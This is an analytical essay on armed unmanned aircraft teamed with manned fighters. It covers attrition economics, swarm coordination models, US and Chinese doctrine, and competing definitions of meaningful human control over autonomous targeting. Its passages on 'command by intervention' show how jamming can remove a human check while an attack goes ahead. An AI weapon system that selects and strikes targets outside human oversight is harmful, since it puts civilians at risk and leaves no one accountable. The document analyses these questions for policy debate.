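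Scharre (2015), in *Unleash the Swarm*, reports that between 2001 and 2008 the US Navy's base budget grew by 22 per cent after inflation and the Air Force's by 27 per cent, while the number of ships fell by 10 per cent and the number of aircraft by 20 per cent. Work and Brimley proposed countering this decline with large quantities of unmanned systems "built to be lost", so that the group survives the loss of many of its members.

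Suppose an air-defence battery has 12 missiles ready and fires two at each attacker. After six attackers, it has none ready for the seventh. If the first six are Valkyries at $7 million each, losing them all costs $42 million, about half the price of an F-35A. Using manned aircraft the same way would mean ordering six pilots to their probable deaths.

Lanchester's square law, a standard model of attrition, gives a rough estimate of how numbers affect a force's strength. If each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it, a force's strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number. A force three times as large can therefore match an enemy whose aircraft are individually nine times as good. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND analysts applied this law to unmanned aircraft and found that it made larger numbers of aircraft much more attractive.

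Thirty-six CCAs cost about as much as 12 F-35s. If the two groups fight and each F-35 is six times as good as a CCA, the F-35s' strength is 6 × 12², or 864, and the CCAs' is 36², or 1,296. The CCAs win, and the square root of the difference gives about 21 survivors. They lose 15 aircraft worth about $410 million and destroy 12 worth $990 million. Few commanders would choose that battle if the 15 lost aircraft had pilots in them.

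The law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at the enemy from the start. This favors the CCAs, since the F-35s would try to fire first from farther away. The losses are also more serious than they look. The Air Force plans to have 150 or more CCAs by the end of the decade, so 15 could be a tenth of the fleet, though *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reports a larger goal for 2032. CCAs cost more than $20 million each, so they are far from disposable, although enthusiasts call such aircraft "attritable", meaning that they are built for reuse but a commander can accept their loss.

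Commanders planned one-way missions before they had robots. Japan ordered pilots to crash into ships in 1944 and 1945, and every navy fires missiles it doesn't expect to recover. With an attritable aircraft, the commander can choose, perhaps during a mission, whether to bring it home like a fighter or expend it like a missile, which seems to be new. This choice changes how commanders plan battles, but it doesn't by itself make the aircraft a different kind of weapon, because how much a commander will risk depends on the aircraft's price, which can change.

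An early War on the Rocks article on these ideas made a similar distinction. It described how unmanned vehicles could go first to draw fire while manned ones followed safely behind, but placed their "revolutionary potential" in networks of autonomous machines.

### When software picks the target

Byrnes focused more on decisions than on tight turns. His argument starts from the OODA loop, fighter pilot John Boyd's theory that each side in combat observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and that the faster side tends to win. People take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to even a simple stimulus, and a computer can make many corrections in that time. Byrnes concluded that no human pilot could win a direct contest with a fully autonomous fighter. He thought that people who planned for unmanned wingmen under a manned leader had overlooked the possibility that the enemy might send autonomous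 fighters against the leader.

An unmanned fighter would be harder to detect if it switched off its data links during an attack. Jamming might also cut those links, which is why the Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* considers weapons that work without human control necessary for defending the island. In either case, nobody can approve the shot when it is taken. If nobody approved the target beforehand either, it is unclear whether the attack is any one person's act.

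In 2014 there was little evidence that anyone could build an autonomous fighter. Byrnes relied partly on a 2008 experiment in which an MIT researcher's software discovered how to manoeuvre into a firing position without examples of good tactics. In 2025, by then a lieutenant colonel, he joined three other officers in warning that the Air Force was moving too fast. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and colleagues, points out that when an AI program beat an F-16 pilot in the AlphaDogfight simulations, it had perfect information about its opponent's position and speed. Real sensors sometimes show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none.

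Some of the article's evidence already looks dated, such as an expert's verdict that AI researchers had made "almost no progress" in carrying knowledge from one field to another. Its point about AlphaDogfight still seems right, that outmanoeuvring a known opponent is much easier than working out which of several doubtful radar contacts is the opponent. But the article is about whether the technology is ready, and a working autonomous fighter might still be a new kind of weapon.

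The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives a reason to think it would be. As Sandner, in *Future Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles (UCAV) And The Ethics Of Responsibility*, explains, Sparrow asks who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people, and rejects each candidate:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack wrong targets, or it may have done something they couldn't have predicted.
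- The commanding officer sent the weapon but didn't choose the target. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

With an ordinary weapon, a person chose the target and can be held responsible for that choice. With an unmanned system, Sandner finds every option for assigning responsibility unsatisfactory but would still hold a human responsible, for lack of a better alternative.

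Supporters of the extension view would reply that the officer is still responsible for sending the weapon. This is convincing if testers have measured how often the weapon errs. It is much less convincing for the FQ-X, which was supposed to learn from every fight and pass the lessons to other aircraft, so by the second week of a war it would differ somewhat from the weapon that was tested.

Byrnes instead draws a comparison with 1994, when American forces shot down two of their own Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, and nobody went to prison. So manned forces can also spread responsibility until nobody bears much of it. Investigators could at least ask which people had made which mistakes, but Sparrow is worried about a case in which everyone did their job properly and the wrong people still died.

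Byrnes is one of the boldest advocates of the separate-class view, but he describes an autonomous fighter that works as intended as "an extension of the will of the person who commanded it", which is a little awkward for that view. He also proposes dividing an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, with the aircraft contacting its operator when a moral question outweighs the tactical risk. Another of his schemes would let it fire freely at unmanned aircraft but require consent before it killed a person. Under these proposals, the FQ-X would fight differently from any manned aircraft, but a person would still decide whom it killed.

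### Four ways to run a swarm

A pilot who leads two drones can tell each one what to do, but with two hundred she would have to give orders to the group. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways a group might carry out those orders.

| Model | How the drones get their tasks | Main strength and weakness | What a manned leader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A central planner collects all the reports and gives each drone a task | Reaches a good plan quickly, but needs a lot of bandwidth and depends on the planner | Be the planner, probably with software to help |
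| Hierarchical | Squad controllers direct the drones, and higher controllers direct the squads | Reacts faster locally, but still needs links between the layers | Command the squads |
| Consensus | The drones vote or hold an auction | Works with little bandwidth, but may take several rounds to settle | Set the task and its limits |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what the others do | Can work without any messages, but is hard to predict | Set goals and rules, mostly in advance |

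Suppose the pilot wants 20 drones to search a valley for radars and has no reason to care which drone searches which part. The drones can divide the valley by auction, without the pilot assigning the parts. Each drone's software calculates how much fuel it would burn to reach each part and broadcasts the figure, and the drone with the lowest figure takes that part. If the enemy shoots down a drone, the rest bid again for its share.

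Under emergent coordination, the drones might exchange no messages. Each could follow two rules, such as keeping a kilometre from its neighbours and moving towards the strongest radar signal. The drones would soon form a ring around the radar, though nobody had ordered them to. They would also surround a civilian airport if the strongest signal came from there.

Centralised and hierarchical control therefore fit a manned leader fairly well, and consensus fits if she cares about the result more than about which aircraft achieves it. Emergent coordination fits badly, because she can't easily foresee what a particular drone will do and can't correct it if jamming has cut her link. But jamming is also the best reason to use emergent coordination. A more recent War on the Rocks article contrasts a swarm that keeps coordinating over short-range links with a rival force in which one operator runs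 many drones, and calls the rival's centralised control a single point of failure.

Still, a swarm can coordinate its movements without choosing its targets. Scharre expects commanders to mix the models, for example by having one person set the swarm's goals while another approves the use of force. The ring of drones could form around the radar and then wait for permission. A manned leader loses the decision only if the swarm also decides what counts as a target, by vote or by rule, and then fires. This is plausible, because Scharre suggests in *Unleash the Swarm* that distributed voting could make target identification more accurate.

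People have fought in decentralised groups too. Scharre traces swarming tactics back to Genghis Khan. He also mentions the Allied paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy on D-Day and were very hard for the Germans to counter. Nobody considers them a new class of weapon. But each paratrooper could recognise a farmer and hold fire, whereas a drone that follows two rules about distance and signal strength could not. So the argument from swarming depends heavily on the argument about who chooses the target.

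### Mines, torpedoes and the empty cockpit

Uncrewed weapons are more than a century old, so the lack of a crew alone does not make a new class of weapon. Work and Brimley trace the first practical unmanned systems to Robert Whitehead's torpedo, which ran in a straight line at a preset depth. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the U.S. Army War College in 2015, Jeffrey Caton lists the Kettering "Bug", an American flying torpedo from about 1917, and the Goliath, a small remote-controlled tank that Germany built more than 7,500 of.

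This history gives the separate-class view some support. Torpedoes, cruise missiles and guided bombs began as unmanned vehicles, and Work and Brimley observe that people now put them in their own category. People might eventually do the same with armed drones. But a category that exists for the convenience of planners and buyers is a weaker distinction than a difference in who makes the attack.

Machines also helped determine which target to hit long before AI became a concern. A naval mine hits whichever ship sets it off. In 1943, German submarines attacked two convoys with torpedoes that homed on sound. The captain chose the convoy, but the noise in the water helped determine which ship the torpedo hit. A loitering munition such as the Harpy works similarly in the air, but it can wait for its target to appear.

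| Weapon | Is anyone aboard? | What settles the particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | No | The crew on the ground |
| Naval mine | No | Which ship sets it off |
| Homing torpedo of 1943 | No | The sound it picks up near where the captain aimed it |
| Harpy | No | Which matching radar switches on |
| Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships | Yes, the ship's crew | Its radar and software |
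| FQ-X with its link off and no approved target | No | Its software |

Unlike the Reaper, which has no one aboard but fires only with a person's approval, the Phalanx sits on a crewed ship and can fire in automatic mode without anyone approving the shot. If weapons are to be divided into classes, whether a person chooses the target is a better basis than whether a person is aboard, because Sparrow's question about blame is easy to answer for the Reaper but harder for the FQ-X.

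That line puts mines and homing torpedoes on the same side as the FQ-X, but they differ in how much the sender leaves open, as with the drone sent to hunt for radars. A mine stays in place and responds to a few simple signals. A homing torpedo runs for minutes near ships that the captain has already decided to attack. An autonomous fighter might search hundreds of kilometres of sky for hours and have to distinguish bombers from airliners. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, and the Harpy probably sits near the middle.

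Caton treats autonomy as a relationship between a system and its operator that can change during a mission, rather than as a fixed property of the system. The same aircraft could wait for approval in the morning and select targets on its own in the afternoon. A separate class based on the choice of target would therefore contain uses of a weapon rather than particular aircraft.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "unmanned combat systems are a new class of weapon". An attack is different in kind when software chooses the specific target and the search is so wide or so long that the person who sent the weapon couldn't reasonably have foreseen what it would hit. A CCA whose pilot approves each missile doesn't meet that description, however cheap or agile it is. It would if the Air Force let the software hunt and fire over a large area without approval.

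## The view that teaming is a stage towards forces led by unmanned systems

If an attack becomes different in kind only when software picks the target during a wide or long search, a software update could turn a drone from an extension of its crew into a separate class of weapon. This suggests a third position, that both earlier views are right but at different times. On this view, an armed drone is an extension of its crew today because people still make the important choices, but drones will later do most of the fighting and people will support them. Teaming is how an armed force moves from the first arrangement to the second.

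American officials have written along these lines, but Chinese military writers have developed the idea most fully.

### Reversing the roles

Chen and Stewart, who studied Chinese work on teaming in April 2025, report that the stated aim is to move from people supported by unmanned systems to unmanned systems supported by people. In this sequence, people first operate the machines, then people and machines coordinate, and finally the machines act autonomously.

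In the operated version of the radar mission, someone on the ground would steer both the scout and the shooter. The coordinated version is roughly the mission as described. In an autonomous version, a commander might order a group of unmanned aircraft to open a corridor through the enemy's air defences by dawn. The group would find the radars, decide which to jam and which to destroy, and attack. A manned aircraft might still come along to refuel the others or relay their messages.

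"Unmanned systems supported by people" is ambiguous, though. It could mean that machines do most of the fighting, or that machines decide what to attack. An air force with 900 unmanned aircraft and 100 manned ones could still require a person to approve every missile launch. The reversal of roles therefore doesn't have to involve machines making decisions, even if the autonomous step seems to.

The reversal could happen even inside an ordinary team. Chen and Stewart describe three ways of dividing scouting, jamming and striking between the manned and unmanned sides. If the drones only scout, the fighter is still the main weapon and the drones serve as better sensors for it. If they jam, the fighter may depend on them to survive but can still make the attack. If they strike while the fighter watches and gives orders, the fighter supports them, even though its pilot is in charge.

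The general direction has official backing. CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) reports that Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and its military commission, called on the PLA to speed up drone warfare research and training. China's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 then said that "future wars will be uncrewed and intelligent". CNA also cites a 2023 industry estimate that Chinese military spending on drones had risen by 67 per cent. This evidence does not establish who would approve an attack. The 2026 articles on self-reorganising swarms and on remaking military organisation suggest that official writing has become more ambitious since Chen and Stewart's study.

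Other Chinese writing is more cautious. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. They found that the PLA intends to use AI throughout the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and to get multiple AI agents to work together. They also found that many decision-makers are starting to recognise major challenges, and that integrating AI might create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. The autonomous stage would presumably suffer most from such weaknesses, since fewer people would be able to notice that something had gone wrong.

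### Why coordination might not last

The third view requires a reason for an armed force that is happy with coordinated teams to move on from them, and the best one is probably competition. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), which covers Chinese writing from 2019 to 2024, attributes the wish for faster progress on swarms partly to a perceived threat from American advances. If each side expects the other to remove the delay caused by human decisions, each has a reason to do so first. Byrnes made much the same argument about the autonomous fighter.

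But the pressure varies between missions. A pilot's reaction time matters a great deal when two aircraft are manoeuvring to shoot at each other and very little in an attack on a fixed target such as a bridge. Competition could therefore push air combat towards autonomy while leaving most attacks on fixed targets under human control indefinitely.

History doesn't fit the three steps very well either. Weapons that help select their own targets, such as naval mines and the Harpy, came before the loyal wingman. Engineers could build them early because the signals they respond to are fairly simple. A single aircraft can also be at several steps at once. A CCA flies itself, takes its tasks from a pilot, and fires only with a person's approval. The sequence works better as a description of how one function, such as flying or choosing targets, might change than as a timetable for a whole force.

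### Command by intervention

The Chinese concept for the human role in a more autonomous force is "command by intervention". As Chen and Stewart describe it, the manned element stays in the rear and lets the machines operate on their own unless it needs to step in.

Navies already do something similar with people. Under the US Navy's "command by negation", subordinate commanders report what they intend to do and go ahead unless a superior overrules them. This works because the subordinates have years of training, share most of the superior's assumptions, and can explain themselves over the radio. The superior can also usually guess which subordinates need close supervision.

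If command by intervention covers attacks as well as movements, the person is on the loop. Suppose the drones alert the commander 30 seconds before firing. The alert takes 5 seconds to reach her, she needs 20 seconds to examine the picture, and her order takes 5 seconds to get back, so she has just enough time to stop a bad attack. If jamming adds 10 seconds, the drones fire before her order arrives. If the drones had needed her approval, the same jamming would have delayed the attack or made them lose the target.

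Under command by intervention, an enemy who jams the link therefore removes the human check without stopping the attack. Planners could program the drones to hold fire whenever they lose contact, but jamming would then stop the attack, and preventing that was one of the main reasons for making the drones autonomous. As a compromise, planners could let the drones continue only against targets that people had already approved, but this would restore much of the human control that autonomy was supposed to make unnecessary.

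The commander must also know when to step in. Galdorisi (2017), in *Designing Unmanned Systems for Military Use*, writes that operators of highly autonomous systems often ask what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. He finds it hard to see how such an operator can be effective. The problem seems worse for command by intervention than for approval, because a person who approves attacks at least knows which decisions will come to her. Being in the rear may help a little, since a commander there is under less immediate threat and may have a staff, but it doesn't help her understand the software.

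### The Pentagon's 2013 roadmap

The American counterpart is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014), a technological plan. Galdorisi quotes its central expectation, that unmanned systems would work seamlessly with manned ones while the department was "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision-making" required for the unmanned part of the force.

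This is less radical than the Chinese aim because it concerns only the unmanned part of the force and does not imply that manned forces would end up in support. The motives were also partly financial. Galdorisi reports that American spending on military personnel rose from $74 billion in 2001 to $159 billion in 2012. Unmanned systems had added to the need for people, and the department wanted to stop using one or more operators for every vehicle. It could do this by automating the flying while people continued to make decisions about weapons.

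The department was also short of money for the machines themselves. The roadmap records a 33.4 per cent cut in one year to research and procurement funding for unmanned aircraft. The 25-year plan came out while this funding was falling, so it was not necessarily a commitment. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, noted that the roadmap distinguished unmanned systems from autonomous ones and raised ethical questions about policy.

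Later American policy kept the expectation but was more careful about weapons. Robert Work, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He made an exception for defence against attacks at machine speed, when he wanted a machine that could protect people. The exception is reasonable for a ship shooting down missiles. It would become much wider if an enemy sent autonomous fighters, because much of an air battle might then count as defence at machine speed.

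Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018) describes a Pentagon roadmap, published that year, in which machines would progress from helping with single tasks to serving as "robotic wingmen" for piloted aircraft. Eventually, people would team with nearly autonomous systems, including swarms. This sequence is close to the Chinese one, but it ends with people and machines still working as a team. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this doesn't guarantee that a person will approve every attack.

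In practice, human control has declined unevenly. Software now flies the CCA prototypes, much as the 2013 roadmap's planners hoped, but a person still controls weapon release more than a decade into the plan. Supporters of the third view can point out that the plan has 12 years left, while critics can argue that the Air Force has automated only what it was always willing to automate.

### The Chinese case for keeping people in charge

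Chinese writers give military reasons for keeping people in command. CNA reports that many of them see teaming as a combination of two sets of strengths. People have combat experience, intuition, initiative and the "art of command". Unmanned systems cost less, feel no fear, can get close to a target and can operate in conditions that people can't. If these writers are right about intuition and initiative, the coordinated step is the best arrangement. But they may only be describing the weaknesses of current software, in which case people's advantage may disappear as the software improves.

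Articles in the PLA's newspaper, 解放军报, have also defended human judgement, an argument with a long history in the PLA. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that weapons are important in war but that people decide its outcome, and Chinese officers still learn this. A writer who predicts that machines will decide wars therefore has to explain how that fits with Mao's teaching.

The political reason is at least as strong. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, which demands absolute leadership over it. Mao's rule, also from 1938, was that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. The Party enforces this through Party committees, which take important decisions in military units, and political officers, who serve alongside commanders. Neither arrangement has an obvious equivalent in a swarm that has lost contact with its headquarters.

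Autonomous weapons would arguably suit the Party rather well, because a drone doesn't join a faction, take bribes or refuse an order to fire. A leadership that has repeatedly purged its senior officers might prefer machines that follow rules written in Beijing. But writing the rules would not give the leadership control over events, and in a crisis it would probably much prefer an officer it could telephone, even an unreliable one. If a Chinese drone shot down an American aircraft near Taiwan because its software had misclassified a turn as an attack, the Party's leaders would face a possible war that none of them had chosen.

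Writers who want both autonomy and control usually propose dividing the work, so that people set the aims and limits and machines carry out the details. The planning software that Zhao and Lü propose works this way. Command by intervention goes further, since the commander keeps the authority to step in but doesn't have to use it. China's diplomatic definition of an autonomous weapon allows for this because it is narrow enough to exclude a weapon that people can still stop.

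How well the reconciliation works depends on how specific the orders are. "Destroy this radar unless a civilian aircraft is within ten kilometres" leaves the machine little to decide, while "Gain control of the air over the strait" leaves it almost everything. In both cases a Party member gave the order, and both fit the formula that people command and machines execute. The formula could therefore describe either the operated step or the autonomous one. That flexibility may explain its popularity, but it limits the formula's use as a guide to what the PLA will build.

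### Chinese aircraft since April 2025

Chen and Stewart found that Chinese work on swarms was more mature than Chinese work on teaming, and that nobody had publicly shown a teaming prototype to be fully operational with ordinary combat units rather than test units. CNA's study of swarm concepts judged that China had largely lagged behind the leading military powers in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous swarms. The two findings are compatible because Chen and Stewart compared two Chinese efforts with each other, while CNA compared China with those powers.

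China has revealed a good deal since then.

| When | What China showed or reported | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Several types of wingman and air-combat drones at a parade in Beijing | Which of them were in service |
| November 2025 | The GJ-11 stealth drone in service, and flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare aircraft | Whether anyone in the manned aircraft was directing it |
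| October 2026 | The GJ-21, a naval version, taking off from and landing on the assault ship *Sichuan* | Whether it can work with manned aircraft at sea |
| November 2026 | A hit with the first shot in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike | How realistic the test was |
| December 2026 | Models of a light fighter in manned and unmanned versions | Whether anyone will build it |

The GJ-11 is the most important of these. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reports that Beijing is now promoting both the live-fire strike and the drone's teaming with J-16 and J-20 fighters. A stealthy combat drone in service goes somewhat beyond what Chen and Stewart could find.

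It is less clear that the GJ-11 has reached the coordinated step. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) relays a description of the operators' work by the state broadcaster CCTV. They control the entire flight from a command cabin and issue instructions to manage the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which it is flying). Training sessions usually last more than six hours, and a transport plane can carry the whole cabin to the front. The description leaves room for a lot of automation, but the work sounds much more like that of a Reaper crew than that of a fighter pilot directing a wingman. CCTV nonetheless says that the GJ-11 will become the "most effective loyal wingman" for China's main combat aircraft.

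A GJ-11 could fly in formation with a J-20 under a ground operator's control or on a route that planners loaded before takeoff, so formation flight alone doesn't show teaming in the narrower sense. For that, the PLA would have to show a pilot in the J-20 giving the drone a task and the drone carrying it out.

The Chinese military analyst Song Zhongping more or less concedes the gap in Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). He distinguishes crewed aircraft that control drones from true unmanned wingmen, which he says need highly advanced AI to accompany fighters in air combat and are still under development. His remark is more persuasive than the praise around it because Global Times, a state newspaper, has no obvious reason to play down Chinese progress.

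The GJ-11 is also a different kind of aircraft from the American CCAs. Global Times reports an estimated takeoff weight of more than 10 tonnes and a weapons bay that can hold loitering munitions for attacking air defences from beyond their detection range. Satam (2026), in *Our Best Look Yet at China’s GJ-11 UCAV*, judges it to be a relatively high-end stealth aircraft rather than a cheap, expendable one. An air force might well build such an aircraft if it wanted unmanned aircraft to take over as its main strike force, but it might also just want a stealthy bomber that risked no crew. The design is therefore only weak evidence that China plans to reverse the roles of manned and unmanned aircraft.

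The light fighter shown in December fits the third view more neatly. Fan and Liang (2026), in *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, describe a pair of models at the Zhuhai airshow stand of AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft manufacturer. The military analyst Fu Qianshao told them that he knew of no precedent for building manned and unmanned versions of a current fighter on the same production line. The PLA could shift gradually from manned to unmanned forces by changing the mix of such aircraft it orders each year, and could shift back if the software performed poorly. However, an unmanned version of a manned design has to keep most of the size and shape that the pilot required, which gives up some of the savings from leaving the pilot out.

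Aviation Week's *China Unveils Fighter Concept For Crewed, Uncrewed Operations* (2026) reports that China also showed two collaborative combat aircraft for its air force at Zhuhai. Outsiders can learn only so much from such displays. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that when CCTV aired footage of two stealth drones at the show without naming them, guesses about their purpose ranged from loyal wingmen to target drones.

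The United States has publicly shown more of the coordinated step than China, which has released nothing as specific as the F-22 pilot's control of a YFQ-44A in October. The PLA may have done the same in private, since it chooses its footage carefully and tends to release it around anniversaries. China has the most developed theory of machines taking over the leading role, but it still publicly describes its best-known combat drone as an aircraft that people control from a cabin for the whole flight.

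## How human control is defined in a team

The GJ-11 with its cabin of operators and the YFQ-44A with its F-22 pilot were both under manned oversight. If oversight only means that somebody is in charge, a drone whose commander switches it on and leaves is also under manned oversight. The term is of little use until someone specifies what the overseer must know about an attack, which decisions she must make herself, and what she must still be able to stop. Governments, campaigners and engineers have all tried to specify this, but they would judge the same borderline attack differently.

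### Any radar in the box

A fighter pilot draws a 30-by-20-kilometre box on her display and authorises an unmanned aircraft to attack any radar of a certain type inside it for the next twenty minutes. Intelligence officers have told her that the enemy uses such radars in the area, but not how many there are or where. Eleven minutes later the aircraft picks up a matching signal, compares the source with stored images, alerts her and fires ten seconds later. The target is a real radar. She could cancel the attack during those ten seconds, but she is dealing with a threat to her own aircraft.

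The pilot chose a type of target, an area and a time period, but she didn't choose this particular radar and never saw it. She was on the loop, but whether ten seconds gave her a real chance to intervene depended partly on her workload and how much she trusted the software.

The same unmanned aircraft can attack without an operator's approval or wait for it, depending on its settings. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole attack by itself. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision.

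### The Pentagon's categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy. Its main rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the Pentagon doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive's categories are more precise:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
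- An autonomous weapon, once somebody activates it, can select and engage targets without further help.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A supervised weapon is therefore one kind of autonomous weapon, not a halfway house.

How the unmanned aircraft in the radar box example is classified depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Pentagon means a discrete set of things, such as one particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, and expressly excludes a type of target, such as a model of tank. The pilot who orders an attack on "any radar of this type" has therefore not selected a specific target group, so her unmanned aircraft is an autonomous weapon. Her ability to cancel makes it an operator-supervised one. If she had instead picked out the three radars of one battery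 from a reconnaissance picture and ordered the aircraft to destroy those, it would have been semi-autonomous, even if the software tracked them down, chose the order of attack and timed each shot.

The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before formal development and three approve them again before a force receives them. Some supervised weapons are exempt, but only if they defend bases, crewed platforms or other unmanned vehicles. Hunting radars looks offensive, so a weapon used for it would need these approvals. One could argue that destroying a radar defends the unmanned aircraft it threatens, since the exemption for unmanned vehicles isn't restricted to attacks already under way. That argument seems strained, though not absurd.

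The reviewers would check, among other things, that the aircraft can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it breaks off or asks for instructions if it can't, such as when the twenty minutes run out before it fires. The reviewers approve a weapon for a kind of mission, not each flight, so after that approval the pilot could draw her box without asking anyone in Washington, subject to her own commander and the rules of engagement. The Air Force would also need the review for any loyal wingman with a hunting mode like this, even if it expected pilots to approve nearly every shot.

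Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the swarm starts out semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear from the directive whether the swarm should now search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation. The swarm may no longer count as semi-autonomous because the tanks have scattered.

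The Pentagon doesn't apply the directive to unarmed platforms, which creates a further problem for teams. In the earlier radar mission, the unarmed scout found the target and the shooter attacked it. If the scout's software chose the target and the shooter just accepted the coordinates, a reviewer who examined only the shooter would miss the important decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would suit a team much better than reviewing each aircraft separately.

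On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. ("Department of War" is now a secondary name for the Department of Defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) The deadline was 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That is a weak standard for a missile, because the corrective action could come after the missile had hit the wrong radar.

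The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more exactly in its June draft of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if something failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. This was only a committee's draft, and the same senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

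### Meaningful human control

Campaigners who wanted a standard that would rule out some weapons settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, trace it to two premises. One is that a machine should not apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a button because a computer tells her to, without really understanding the situation, isn't exercising control, so having a human in the loop does not by itself ensure meaningful control.

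Human control has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements, taken from earlier work by Ekelhof and Eklund, that most definitions share. Operators must have enough training and information to make good decisions about the weapon. They must be able to intervene effectively, which requires time to understand what is happening. Engineers must test the weapon until it behaves predictably. Somebody must be accountable at every stage of the weapon's life, from design to retirement.

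The radar box could meet three of these with decent training, testing and paperwork. Intervention is the doubtful one. A pilot under threat could perhaps read the alert in ten seconds, but she could hardly judge the picture. With a minute's warning and no threat, she might meet the intervention requirement.

Some campaigners would object even then. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) traces the problem with autonomous weapons to the "target profile". The user describes a kind of target, and so doesn't choose, or even know, which particular thing the weapon will attack or exactly when and where. This is true of the radar box however long the warning lasts, although a pilot who used the warning well would at least learn what the target was. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control.

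In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system, which here includes people and organisations as well as the machine, responds to the relevant human reasons. The test is whether its behaviour would change if a fact that ought to matter changed. Suppose a mobile clinic parks beside the radar. The system tracks this reason to hold fire if the aircraft's software would recognise the clinic and stop the attack, or if the pilot would see it and cancel, but not if the missile would arrive regardless.

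*Tracing* means that one can follow the attack back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may fairly blame them for the result. Suppose the manufacturer knows that its software sometimes confuses this radar with one at civilian airports but never told the squadron. The pilot then could not have understood what she was authorising. Someone at the company might satisfy the condition instead, but that would be of little help to a court trying the pilot.

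An aircraft could meet the two conditions while out of contact, with nobody watching the attack, if its software responds to enough of the right facts and its commander understands its limits. It could fail both if its pilot approves every shot without looking. The conditions seem to capture what people care about better than a person's position in the loop does, though they are much harder to check. A tester can measure how long an operator has to press "cancel", but there is no complete list of the facts that ought to make an aircraft hold fire.

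### The Red Cross, the UN group and China

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is less interested in defining control than in limiting what a weapon may do on its own. Madison and colleagues summarise its ethical reason: killing should involve human intent, and people shouldn't reduce it to an algorithm. In 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and also those that target people. For all others it proposed limits:

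- on targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
- on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situation, for example to places without civilians
- on supervision, so that a person can intervene in time

An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and the software is designed to detect radars, not people, although the radar's crew might well die in the strike. The box and the twenty-minute limit are the kind of restrictions the ICRC had in mind. The attack would probably be acceptable over open sea or empty desert if the pilot had more than ten seconds. Almost anywhere else, a box of 600 square kilometres will contain villages, and the ICRC's limits would weigh against the attack.

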